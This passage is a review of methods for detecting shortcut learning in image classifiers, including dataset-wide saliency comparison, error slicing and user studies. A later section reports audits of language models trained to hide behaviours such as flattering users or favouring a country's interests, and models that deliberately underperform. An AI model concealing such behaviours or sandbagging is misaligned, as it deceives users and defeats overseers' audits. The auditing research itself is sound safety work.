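Comparing errors with successes on many attributes isn't enough to identify a failure mode, because some differences can arise by chance. A test at the 5% level will wrongly flag an irrelevant attribute one time in 20, so testing 100 irrelevant attributes yields five false failure modes on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that even eight tests give a 34% chance of a false discovery, and an automatic search may try thousands of groups.

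Bissoto and colleagues used a simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction. It divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 100 attributes would have to pass at 0.05%. The diseased bones would pass, because if the six films were a random draw from the 400, the chance of three or more errors among them would be about 0.02%. However, the radiologist picked this attribute after seeing the errors, and nobody can count how many others a person considers while looking at ten films. The correction also makes real but small groups harder to detect. Chung and colleagues use a less strict method that limits the share of discoveries that are false, and also require the difference in performance to be large enough to matter.

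Even a group of errors that obviously belong together can mislead people. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual for that object.

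Only 51% of the testable descriptions were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from one clustering method, 49% for groups from another and 35% for random samples of errors. Clustering therefore helped, though only the first method was significantly better than random samples. But a description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few.

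Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the clustering methods favour errors. A group might consist mostly of giraffes behind trees that the model missed, even if the model detects most giraffes behind trees. The researchers advise people to test their descriptions of groups on new data, and suggest that future tools look for examples that contradict those descriptions.

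## Comparing explanations across a whole dataset

Searching for error groups works only if the model makes errors, and a model whose shortcut always matches the label in the test set may make none. Saliency maps might still expose the shortcut, because they should differ when the model reaches correct answers in different ways. Some researchers therefore compute a map for every image in a dataset and compare them, which also makes it harder to select only the maps they like best.

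### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method for comparing explanations across a whole dataset, in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy.

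Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's score and divides it among the components of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. For example, if a component with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two components, those components get relevances of 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total, so the pixels' relevances add up to the model's score.

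On photographs of horses, the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag that nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

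None of the nine medical cases included a discovery like this, in which a saliency map gave the first evidence of an unsuspected shortcut. But the tag was unusually easy to find, because it was a visible object in a corner of the picture, far from the horse.

Finding the tag this way meant looking at maps one by one. SpRAy automates much of that work:

1. Make a map for every image of one class, such as "horse".
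2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which makes them quicker and easier to compare.
3. Link each map to the maps most like it. A common measure of the similarity between maps hᵢ and hⱼ is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The number σ sets how quickly it falls.
4. Divide the maps into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The calculation produces a series of numbers (eigenvalues) that shows how many clusters there are. If the maps formed four completely separate clusters, the first four numbers would be zero, so a jump after the fourth suggests four clusters.
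5. Look at the images in each cluster, especially the unusual clusters, and work out what they share.

The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps formed four clusters. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag probably ended up in different places once the maps were resized to the same shape, which suggests that SpRAy groups maps by where the highlighted areas are rather than what they contain.

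SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network took square images as input, so the software padded the edges of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this border as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. They had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye, so it is better evidence for comparing maps systematically than the copyright tag is.

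### Shortcuts that move around the image

SpRAy has more trouble when a spurious feature can appear anywhere in an image. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that detects melanoma. Some photographs showed rulers, which are common beside malignant moles, and the researchers had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma images. The maps of images with the circle formed a cluster, but those of images with rulers were scattered among the rest. The images with rulers did form a cluster when the researchers compared the relevance of the network's internal features and ignored their position.

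Another solution is to align the images. This suits brain scans better than images of moles, because brains share a common layout and moles don't. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes warping each map to fit a standard brain before clustering.

A shortcut may also be too common to stand out. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to images of diseased digestive tracts, and the network relied so heavily on the features that detected it that they did not clearly appear as outliers. An unusual cluster may also be a rare but real sign of disease, so an expert still has to judge it.

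### Visual features that go with errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) introduces Barlow, a tool that starts from a model's errors and describes them in terms of visual features. It takes these features from a second network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to an image, whose features people find easier to recognise. For each class, Barlow selects the 20 features that best indicate whether the tested model will fail, then builds a small decision tree that splits the images by how strongly a feature is present. It illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most, heatmaps of those images, and versions altered to exaggerate the feature.

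Singla and colleagues tested a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network failed to recognise 30.9% of the purses. One feature appeared to represent a buckle. In the photographs where this feature was weak, the error rate was 41.8%, and those photographs accounted for 64% of the errors. This implies an error rate of about 21% where the feature was strong. With some 1,300 photographs in a class, such a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search through many features.

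Singla and colleagues call the buckle on a purse an overemphasised feature, because it is a real part of many purses but the model depends on it too much. Greenery around a monastery is a spurious feature, and the error rate on monasteries was 24.8 percentage points higher than average when the greenery was absent. The remedy depends on the kind of feature, so they suggest adding photographs of monasteries in other surroundings, but hiding the buckle in some of the training photographs of purses.

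Barlow can't tell whether a feature is relevant, so a person has to recognise the feature and decide. In one study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each looked at two classes. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. One noticed that the model seemed to be using a hair detector to recognise seat belts.

The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. Purses without buckles, for example, might be soft cloth bags that are harder to recognise for other reasons. The heatmaps show where the second network detects a buckle, which doesn't prove that the tested model uses the buckle. Using a second network does mean that Barlow doesn't need a faithful map of the tested model.

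### Counting right answers with the wrong evidence

Barlow depends on errors, so it can miss a shortcut that always gives the right answer. *Shared Interest* takes correct answers into account as well. In this method, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare each saliency map with the evidence that a person has marked, such as the outline of a mole. If S is the area the map highlights and G is the area the person marked, there are three scores:

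- saliency coverage = the overlap of S and G / S, the share of the highlighted area that is real evidence;
- ground truth coverage = the overlap of S and G / G, the share of the real evidence that the map highlights;
- intersection over union = the overlap of S and G / the total area covered by either.

Suppose a mole covers 100 squares of a grid and the map highlights 50 squares, 40 of them on the mole. Saliency coverage is 80%, ground truth coverage is 40%, and intersection over union is 40/110, or 36%. Combining the scores with whether the answer was correct gives eight classes:

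| How the map compares with the marked evidence | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same area | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only part of the evidence | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The evidence and much else | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Little or no overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The "sufficient context" class contains correct answers that seem to rest on the wrong evidence. In one example, the map for a correctly labelled snowmobile highlighted the rider's helmet. An author who uses this method can report how many of a model's correct answers fall into this class instead of showing a single example.

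A dermatologist used the tool for 30 minutes to examine a melanoma classifier. The dermatologist was willing to overlook a few cases in which the classifier apparently relied on nearby skin or stray objects, but concluded "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

Low overlap doesn't always mean bad evidence, though. Cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a mole, and the same dermatologist wondered whether the classifier had detected subtle signs in the surrounding skin. When a machine learning researcher used the tool on beer reviews, some of the "sufficient context" cases turned out to be reviews that people had annotated incorrectly.

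How researchers turn a map into a definite area also affects the count. For the melanoma classifier, Boggust and colleagues highlighted the five image patches that most supported its answer. If a mole fits inside one patch, at least four of the five patches will lie outside it, even if the classifier relied almost entirely on the mole.

The number of correct answers that appear to rest on the wrong evidence depends on how faithful the maps are, which Boggust and colleagues treat as a separate question. Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses 1,000 moles from the moles themselves, but the explanation method highlights the wrong area 20% of the time. The tool would count about 200 of those diagnoses as based on the wrong evidence, though all of them were based on the moles. A larger dataset wouldn't lower that 20% share.

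The count can also be too low because Shared Interest compares only locations. The glaucoma maps of Sourget and colleagues would show good overlap, even though the network could use the size of the optic disc as a shortcut.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

A faithful map may also look like nonsense. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) searched for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough for a network to give its original answer. They tested images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence.

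One network correctly classified 92.5% of the full photographs and the same share of versions that kept only the best 5% of the pixels, or about 51 of 1,024. With a random 5%, the network did no better than guessing. Four people who looked at similar 5% images identified 19% of them, compared with about 94% of full photographs. Carter and colleagues call this problem overinterpretation, in which a model treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class.

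They also trained new networks on the reduced photographs alone, and these did about as well on other reduced photographs. They concluded that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that link images to labels. That may overstate the case, because the pixels were selected to preserve the original network's answer. If the selection tended to keep the lower edge for ships and the upper edge for aeroplanes, a new network could learn the answer from which pixels remained.

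The experiment also shows which pixels are enough for the network to classify an image, but the network may use others when given the whole image. The pixels that are enough also differ between networks. One network classified images reduced to the 5% of pixels selected for it with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8% on those images.

Comparing errors with successes is more informative. Networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given level of confidence on images they misclassified than on images they got right. This is surprising because they were less confident about the misclassified images overall. Wrong answers therefore seem to have been based on less evidence, a pattern that correct examples alone could not have revealed.

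Carter and colleagues also warn against explanation methods designed to produce maps that match people's expectations. If a network relies on scattered pixels, a map that outlines the object is misleading. This makes it harder to compare explanation methods using Shared Interest, because the method with the best overlap may be the one that most exaggerates how sensible the model's behavior is.

### Explanations in words

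Some features are hard to show on any map. Covering part of a snake hides both its body and its scaly texture, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, propose explaining image classifiers in words instead. Their method, FaithTrace, works in four steps:

1. Use language models to suggest 130 phrases that might explain the answer, such as "orange plumage".
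2. Link the classifier's internal features to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.
3. For each phrase, find the direction in which the classifier's features would have to change to match the phrase better.
4. Measure how quickly the score for the chosen class rises in that direction, and report the phrases for which it rises fastest.

In symbols, if y is the class score and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, a phrase's influence is ∇y · v.

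The researchers tested FaithTrace separately on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. On the standard network ResNet-50, only 0.7% of FaithTrace's top three phrases pointed in a direction that lowered the score for the wrong answer, compared with 18.3% for the best rival method. But FaithTrace chooses phrases by the same measure that this test uses, so it was almost certain to do better. Another test used larger changes in the same directions, so it was not very independent of that measure either.

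In one case, a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Rival methods explained the error with vague phrases such as "bird in motion", while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most of the herons in the training photographs were in wetlands, so the background may well have caused the error. But this is a showcase example, and checking the training photographs provides weaker evidence than placing the jay against another background would.

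FaithTrace can describe a habitat or a texture without locating it precisely, but it can only use the phrases on its list. A language model asked why a picture might show an aeroplane is unlikely to produce "blue padding at the edges", so the method could easily miss the kind of shortcut that SpRAy found.

### Removing a shortcut

Researchers increasingly use explanations to remove shortcuts as well as to find them. Removing a shortcut also tests the explanation. If the explanation identified the right cause, the model should improve on images where the shortcut fails.

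Pahde and colleagues start with a few images that contain the spurious feature. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the network's internal activity on these images from its activity on others, which gives a direction that represents the feature. When they ranked the remaining images along this direction, they found rulers and pacemakers that nobody had labelled. They can then suppress the direction, or retrain the network with a penalty for using it.

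They tested these corrections on images with the spurious feature added to every class, so that it no longer indicated the answer. All the corrections improved accuracy on these images but did not always remove the shortcut. After one of the milder corrections, the melanoma network was right on 87% of clean images but only 60% of images with the black circle. The same correction worked better on chest X-rays that they had artificially brightened, where accuracy was 81% on clean images and 76% on brightened ones. The direction was useful here even though no map could have marked the brightness as a region.

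Suppressing a direction can cause what Pahde and colleagues call "collateral damage". If a melanoma network represents skin tone and mole colour in overlapping ways, removing one may weaken the other.

Other tools change the training data or the model's list of concepts. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes a tool that removes spurious features from the training data, and the retrained models did nearly as well as models trained on clean data. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) covers models that classify images using recognisable concepts. Users mark the concepts that seem irrelevant, and the tool removes them before retraining. The researchers had added suspicious candidate concepts to one model's list and told participants in the instructions that the models relied on spurious correlations,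 so the study provides little evidence about whether people would have suspected a problem unprompted.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares several corrections under harder conditions, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Corrections based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped develop. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the model changes its answer, then asks an expert whether the correct answer has changed too. If a model that detects smiles switches to "smiling" because a watermark has become bolder, the expert says no, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The method requires no heatmap, and the expert doesn't have to suspect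 watermarks in advance.

Most of the other corrections needed someone to label which images contained the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this with SpRAy, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images had the feature without the associated label, or the label without the feature. The shortage of such images also made it hard to choose the best version of a correction. A hospital whose X-rays show a drain beside almost every collapsed lung, for example, would have few images of collapsed lungs without drains on which to check whether its model had stopped relying on drains.

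## Whether explanation methods reveal unsuspected shortcuts

Most of the corrections that Delzer and Bender compared work only if someone already knows about the spurious feature, and explanation methods may have the same limitation. The fourth step of the argument is that explanation methods can show why failures arise, and the main objection is that they often miss faults nobody suspected.

Researchers can test this objection by planting shortcuts in training data. They then know what the model relies on, which nobody knew when the SP1 and TBP maps missed the binding sites.

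### Three planted features

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The hand models sorted children into five stages of growth. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as children before puberty.

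To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images without the feature that the model had not assigned to the class linked to it. They added the feature and counted how often the model switched to that class. A "spurious" model switched more than 85% of the time, while a "normal" model switched less than 10% of the time, whichever feature they added.

They tested three families of explanation methods:

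- Feature attribution scores the importance of each pixel, which gives a saliency map. They used four such methods.
- Concept activation measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that represents it, as Pahde and colleagues did for spurious features. It then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for the class.
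- Training-point ranking estimates how much each training image affected the model's performance on a given test image, and lists the most influential ones first.

The researchers scored how alike two saliency maps looked, with 1 meaning identical. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

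| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of an image with the feature, and an ideal map marking only the feature | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the feature | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the feature | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows how well the maps work when the user knows what to look for. They located the tag fairly well but not the blur. Even a perfect map would have helped only a little with blur, because it would mark the background without showing that the blurring mattered, much as the glaucoma maps marked the optic disc but not its size. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can also use cues in medical images that people can't easily see.

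The second row represents a user who sees only images without the feature. High similarity would mean that nothing in the maps could alert the user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the tag to this user. However, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. The conclusion is still reasonable in practice, because an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and two normal models might also produce different maps.

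Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models.

Training-point ranking did better when the feature was known. When a test image contained the tag, the stripes or the blur, the top-ranked training images for the spurious model included more with the same feature. But the user has to choose such a test image and then notice what the top images share. One common quality measure, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class, also rose for spurious models, so someone relying on it would have trusted the faulty models more.

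### False alarms

An explanation method can also make a model appear to use a feature that it doesn't use. When an image contained the tag, the normal model's maps looked moderately similar to the spurious model's (third row of the table).

Comparing the normal model's maps with the ideal tag map gives a more worrying result. For the dog photographs, the simplest gradient maps scored 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one, so they highlighted the tag slightly more for the model that barely responded to it. For the knee X-rays, the spurious model's maps scored higher, as expected, but the gap was small (0.51 against 0.42). Concept activation seemed less prone to false alarms.

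The similarity measure has problems. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied it to pictures of simple shapes and found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for a known feature, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. In Adebayo and colleagues' setting, pairs of random images scored almost zero, so the problem may be less severe there. Still, a score of 0.76 doesn't show that a person looking at the map would see a highlighted tag.

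### Why it helps to know what to look for

A user who suspects the tag can choose an image that contains it, ask for an explanation of the class it indicates, and check whether the map highlights it. A user who doesn't suspect it has to make the same choices by luck and then recognise the tag as a problem. Concept activation depends even more on the user suspecting the tag, because it tests only the concepts that the user supplies.

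Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that cuts images into segments and uses the segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to propose any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

However, a user may be unaware of a shortcut either because they have no images that contain the feature, as the second row of the table assumes, or because they have many such images but don't suspect that the model relies on the feature. The second situation is common in ordinary test sets. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright tag, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged photograph 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag without having suspected it.

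The experiment is therefore strong evidence that saliency maps are unreliable for features that are hard to see or missing from the images a user inspects, but weaker evidence that they can't expose a common, visible feature. Yet people in the same study who weren't warned about the planted features did not reliably reject the spurious models, whichever method they used. Because of false alarms, anyone who notices a highlighted tag should remove it and see whether the model's answer changes.

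### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo and colleagues asked whether explanations contain information about unknown shortcuts even if people can't see it. They used computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise. For each feature and explanation method, they measured this in four steps:

1. Train 100 models that rely on the planted feature and 100 that don't, from different random starting weights.
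2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to decide, from a single explanation, which kind of model produced it.
4. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. The lowest average loss any classifier could achieve here is 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The loss was hard to estimate in practice, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

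Using saliency maps, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one collection of shapes and 99–100% on the other. Across the two collections, it was right 68–89% of the time using training-point ranking and 57–74% using a concept-based method. On the second collection, its accuracy with saliency maps was at least 98% even for images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to an unaffected class, although people could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps.

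This is good evidence that relying on a shortcut can broadly change a model's explanations, but it doesn't show that anyone could use the change to find an unsuspected shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 models labelled by whether they relied on the feature in question, and an engineer who could build such a collection would already know about that feature. A fairer test of the title's claim about unknown shortcuts would be to train the classifier on several kinds of shortcut and test it on a new kind. Hospital images also vary far more than computer-generated shapes.

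### Whether behavioural testing is enough

Some critics object more broadly that a saliency map shows only which parts of particular images mattered to the model, and that people could learn this by looking at how the model handled its test images and what the affected images had in common. Such behavioural testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, gave the first evidence of a shortcut in seven of the nine medical cases.

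Explanation methods can reveal shortcuts that cause few or no errors on the available images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that averages saliency over meaningful segments of each image and collects the results in a table. The method revealed reliance on a shortcut that had little effect on accuracy and that standard tests could miss. The aeroplane padding is a better example, because a person looking through the original photographs would not have seen it.

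Explanation methods also overlap with behavioural tests, since SHAP and in silico mutagenesis amount to a behavioural test repeated many times. Unlike an ordinary edit, they have the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide beforehand which part of the input to alter, but a person still has to recognise what the highlighted part contains.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) objects to using explanations to support decisions about individual patients. It recommends thorough validation on internal and external data instead, and warns against requiring medical AI to be explainable. According to the summary by Cinà, Röber and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), part of the reason is that users often can't tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible and fall back on intuition.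 If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

A large recent test supports this objection. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH films and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, so a reliable warning would have been valuable. For each saliency map, the researchers divided the share of the highlighting inside the chest by the share of the picture the chest covered. They checked whether this score distinguished correct positive findings from false alarms.

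The map score hardly distinguished errors from correct answers, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62. A simple measure of the network's confidence, how far its output exceeded the threshold, gave AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69. The researchers also built an error detector from confidence measures at NIH and added the map score to it. Even on an optimistic estimate, this raised the AUC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital. For one network, adding the score made the detector worse in Hanoi, because maps concentrated on the chest were associated with errors at NIH but with correct answers in Hanoi.

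For some networks there is a mathematical reason to expect little from the maps. If the network averages each detector's grid just before its final layer, the class score is

y = b + Σₖ wₖ × mean(Aₖ) = b + mean(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the grid of detector k, wₖ is its weight and b is a constant. The sum inside the last bracket is the saliency map, before the step that removes negative values. The map's average is therefore the score itself, apart from the constant. The map shows where the score came from, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

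The study is a limited test of shortcuts. A chest drain lies inside the chest, so a map that highlighted one would count as well placed. A doctor might also notice what a single number leaves out. With labels from Stanford, the map scores did help detect diseases that the networks had missed there, raising the AUC by 0.030 for one network and 0.052 for the other. But a hospital would have to label its own films to get that benefit.

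Cinà and colleagues reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that validation and explanation can be used together. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. They also argue that the problem with single cases applies mostly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction.

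The point about trials is stronger, as long as an odd explanation leads to a test. Rejecting a model because of its maps alone could mean rejecting a good model over a false alarm. An explanation might also reveal a shortcut that validation can miss because many hospitals share it. Neither point gives a doctor much reason to trust a heatmap of one patient's X-ray.

### Recent attempts to find faults without a suspect

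Newer tools try to propose the suspicious feature as well as test it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one for models that classify text. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and lists surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. Each pattern comes with a short program that checks whether a text contains it, so the pattern is easy to count. Researchers don't have to think of the shortcut in advance, but the tool can only propose patterns that a language model can put into words and code.

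*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers planted five spurious sounds in training data and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The researchers' tool looks for concepts that recur in explanations of which moments of a recording mattered to the classifier. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had learned no shortcut. These results are much better than those from 2022, but five planted sounds are too few to show how often the tool would succeed.

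*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a model asked to distinguish normal from abnormal chest X-rays relied heavily on a concept named "wiring". The images that activated this concept most showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Medical researchers already knew to suspect such devices, so the study did not uncover a new kind of shortcut.

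### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers who test language models usually plant a hidden behaviour instead of a shortcut, but they also want to know whether looking inside a model reveals a fault the investigator doesn't know about. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. Another language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

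The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by giving the model many varied passages of text to continue, without using any internal information. Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some groups of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but made the investigator less successful with others. The worst tool used steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to push the model towards honesty. Success fell to 22.3%, partly because steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

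*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version of that tool uncovered about 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in two groups of these models, compared with 42–44% without steering. The original failure was therefore due at least partly to the particular tool. But the text-continuation tool had already reached 83–87% on the same two groups, so this result doesn't show that access to a model's internals beats good behavioural testing.

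Behavioural testing can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which investigators who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Some tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The translations stated the word at 14–27% of the positions in the text, often enough for a reader who didn't know the word to notice it. However, the translator could have guessed the word from the hints. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such translations reveal hidden knowledge, reliance on a misleading hint, or a fabrication. They improved the scores and reduced the number of false claims, but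 found that training the translator longer could make it worse at some of these tasks.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that researchers had not planted in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short program that picks random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the program named its two settings "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". This behavioural test was enough to show that the names had misled the model.

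The researchers then gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit like this one, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading internal activity didn't improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in tests with planted behaviours. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the translations only 0.6% of the time.

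Each question named the suspected cause, so this experiment tested whether the tools could help confirm a suspicion, which should be easier than forming one. The tools might still help an investigator think of a cause to test, but the investigator would then need to edit the prompt to check it.

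## Whether explanations help people notice errors

An explanation can show the relevant feature, as the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested usually did, but the person looking at it still has to realise that something is wrong. Researchers often promote explanations as a way to find a model's faults, but *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost no work had rigorously tested this. Testing it properly requires showing people some wrong outputs.

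### Guessing the model's wrong answer

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online crowd workers photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. The workers saw each photograph with its correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random. In one condition, the workers also saw five saliency maps, which should have helped them if the maps explained how the classifier went wrong.

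The maps made workers worse at guessing. In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Most of them took part in both conditions, which used different photographs. A stricter experiment therefore used separate groups of workers and the same 200 photographs for both conditions. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their apparent cause. These are the results of the stricter experiment:

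| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Right with maps | Right without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Classifier named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| Classifier confused two things that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Classifier relied on the background | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

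Only the differences for look-alikes and backgrounds were statistically significant. Look-alikes account for nearly all of the overall drop, and the design of the task may partly explain why. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a leopard can pick "jaguar" out of four random alternatives without thinking about the classifier, so the maps may only have been a distraction.

The result for backgrounds reflects worse on saliency maps, because the maps should have been useful there. The classifier seemed to have used a shortcut, such as labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when no curtain was visible, and a map highlighting the bathroom should have been a clue. There were only 18 such photographs, but the first experiment found a similar drop, from 75% to 54%.

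The researchers told the workers that every label was wrong, so the experiment tested whether maps help people understand an error they already know about, rather than whether maps help them notice one.

### Deciding whether a model is fit to sell

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted, and saliency maps, then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the models were sound, and the researchers had introduced faults into the others.

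The median rating for a sound model was 4 with two of the saliency methods and 3 with the third. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers said this model's maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. Testers rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see the predicted breeds were wrong.

The drop from 4 to 2 suggests that maps can make people suspicious of a shortcut. But every tester saw maps, so we can't tell how they would have rated the same model without them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task they know little about.

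### Clinicians and biased models

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have, so the drop could be quite different in everyday practice.

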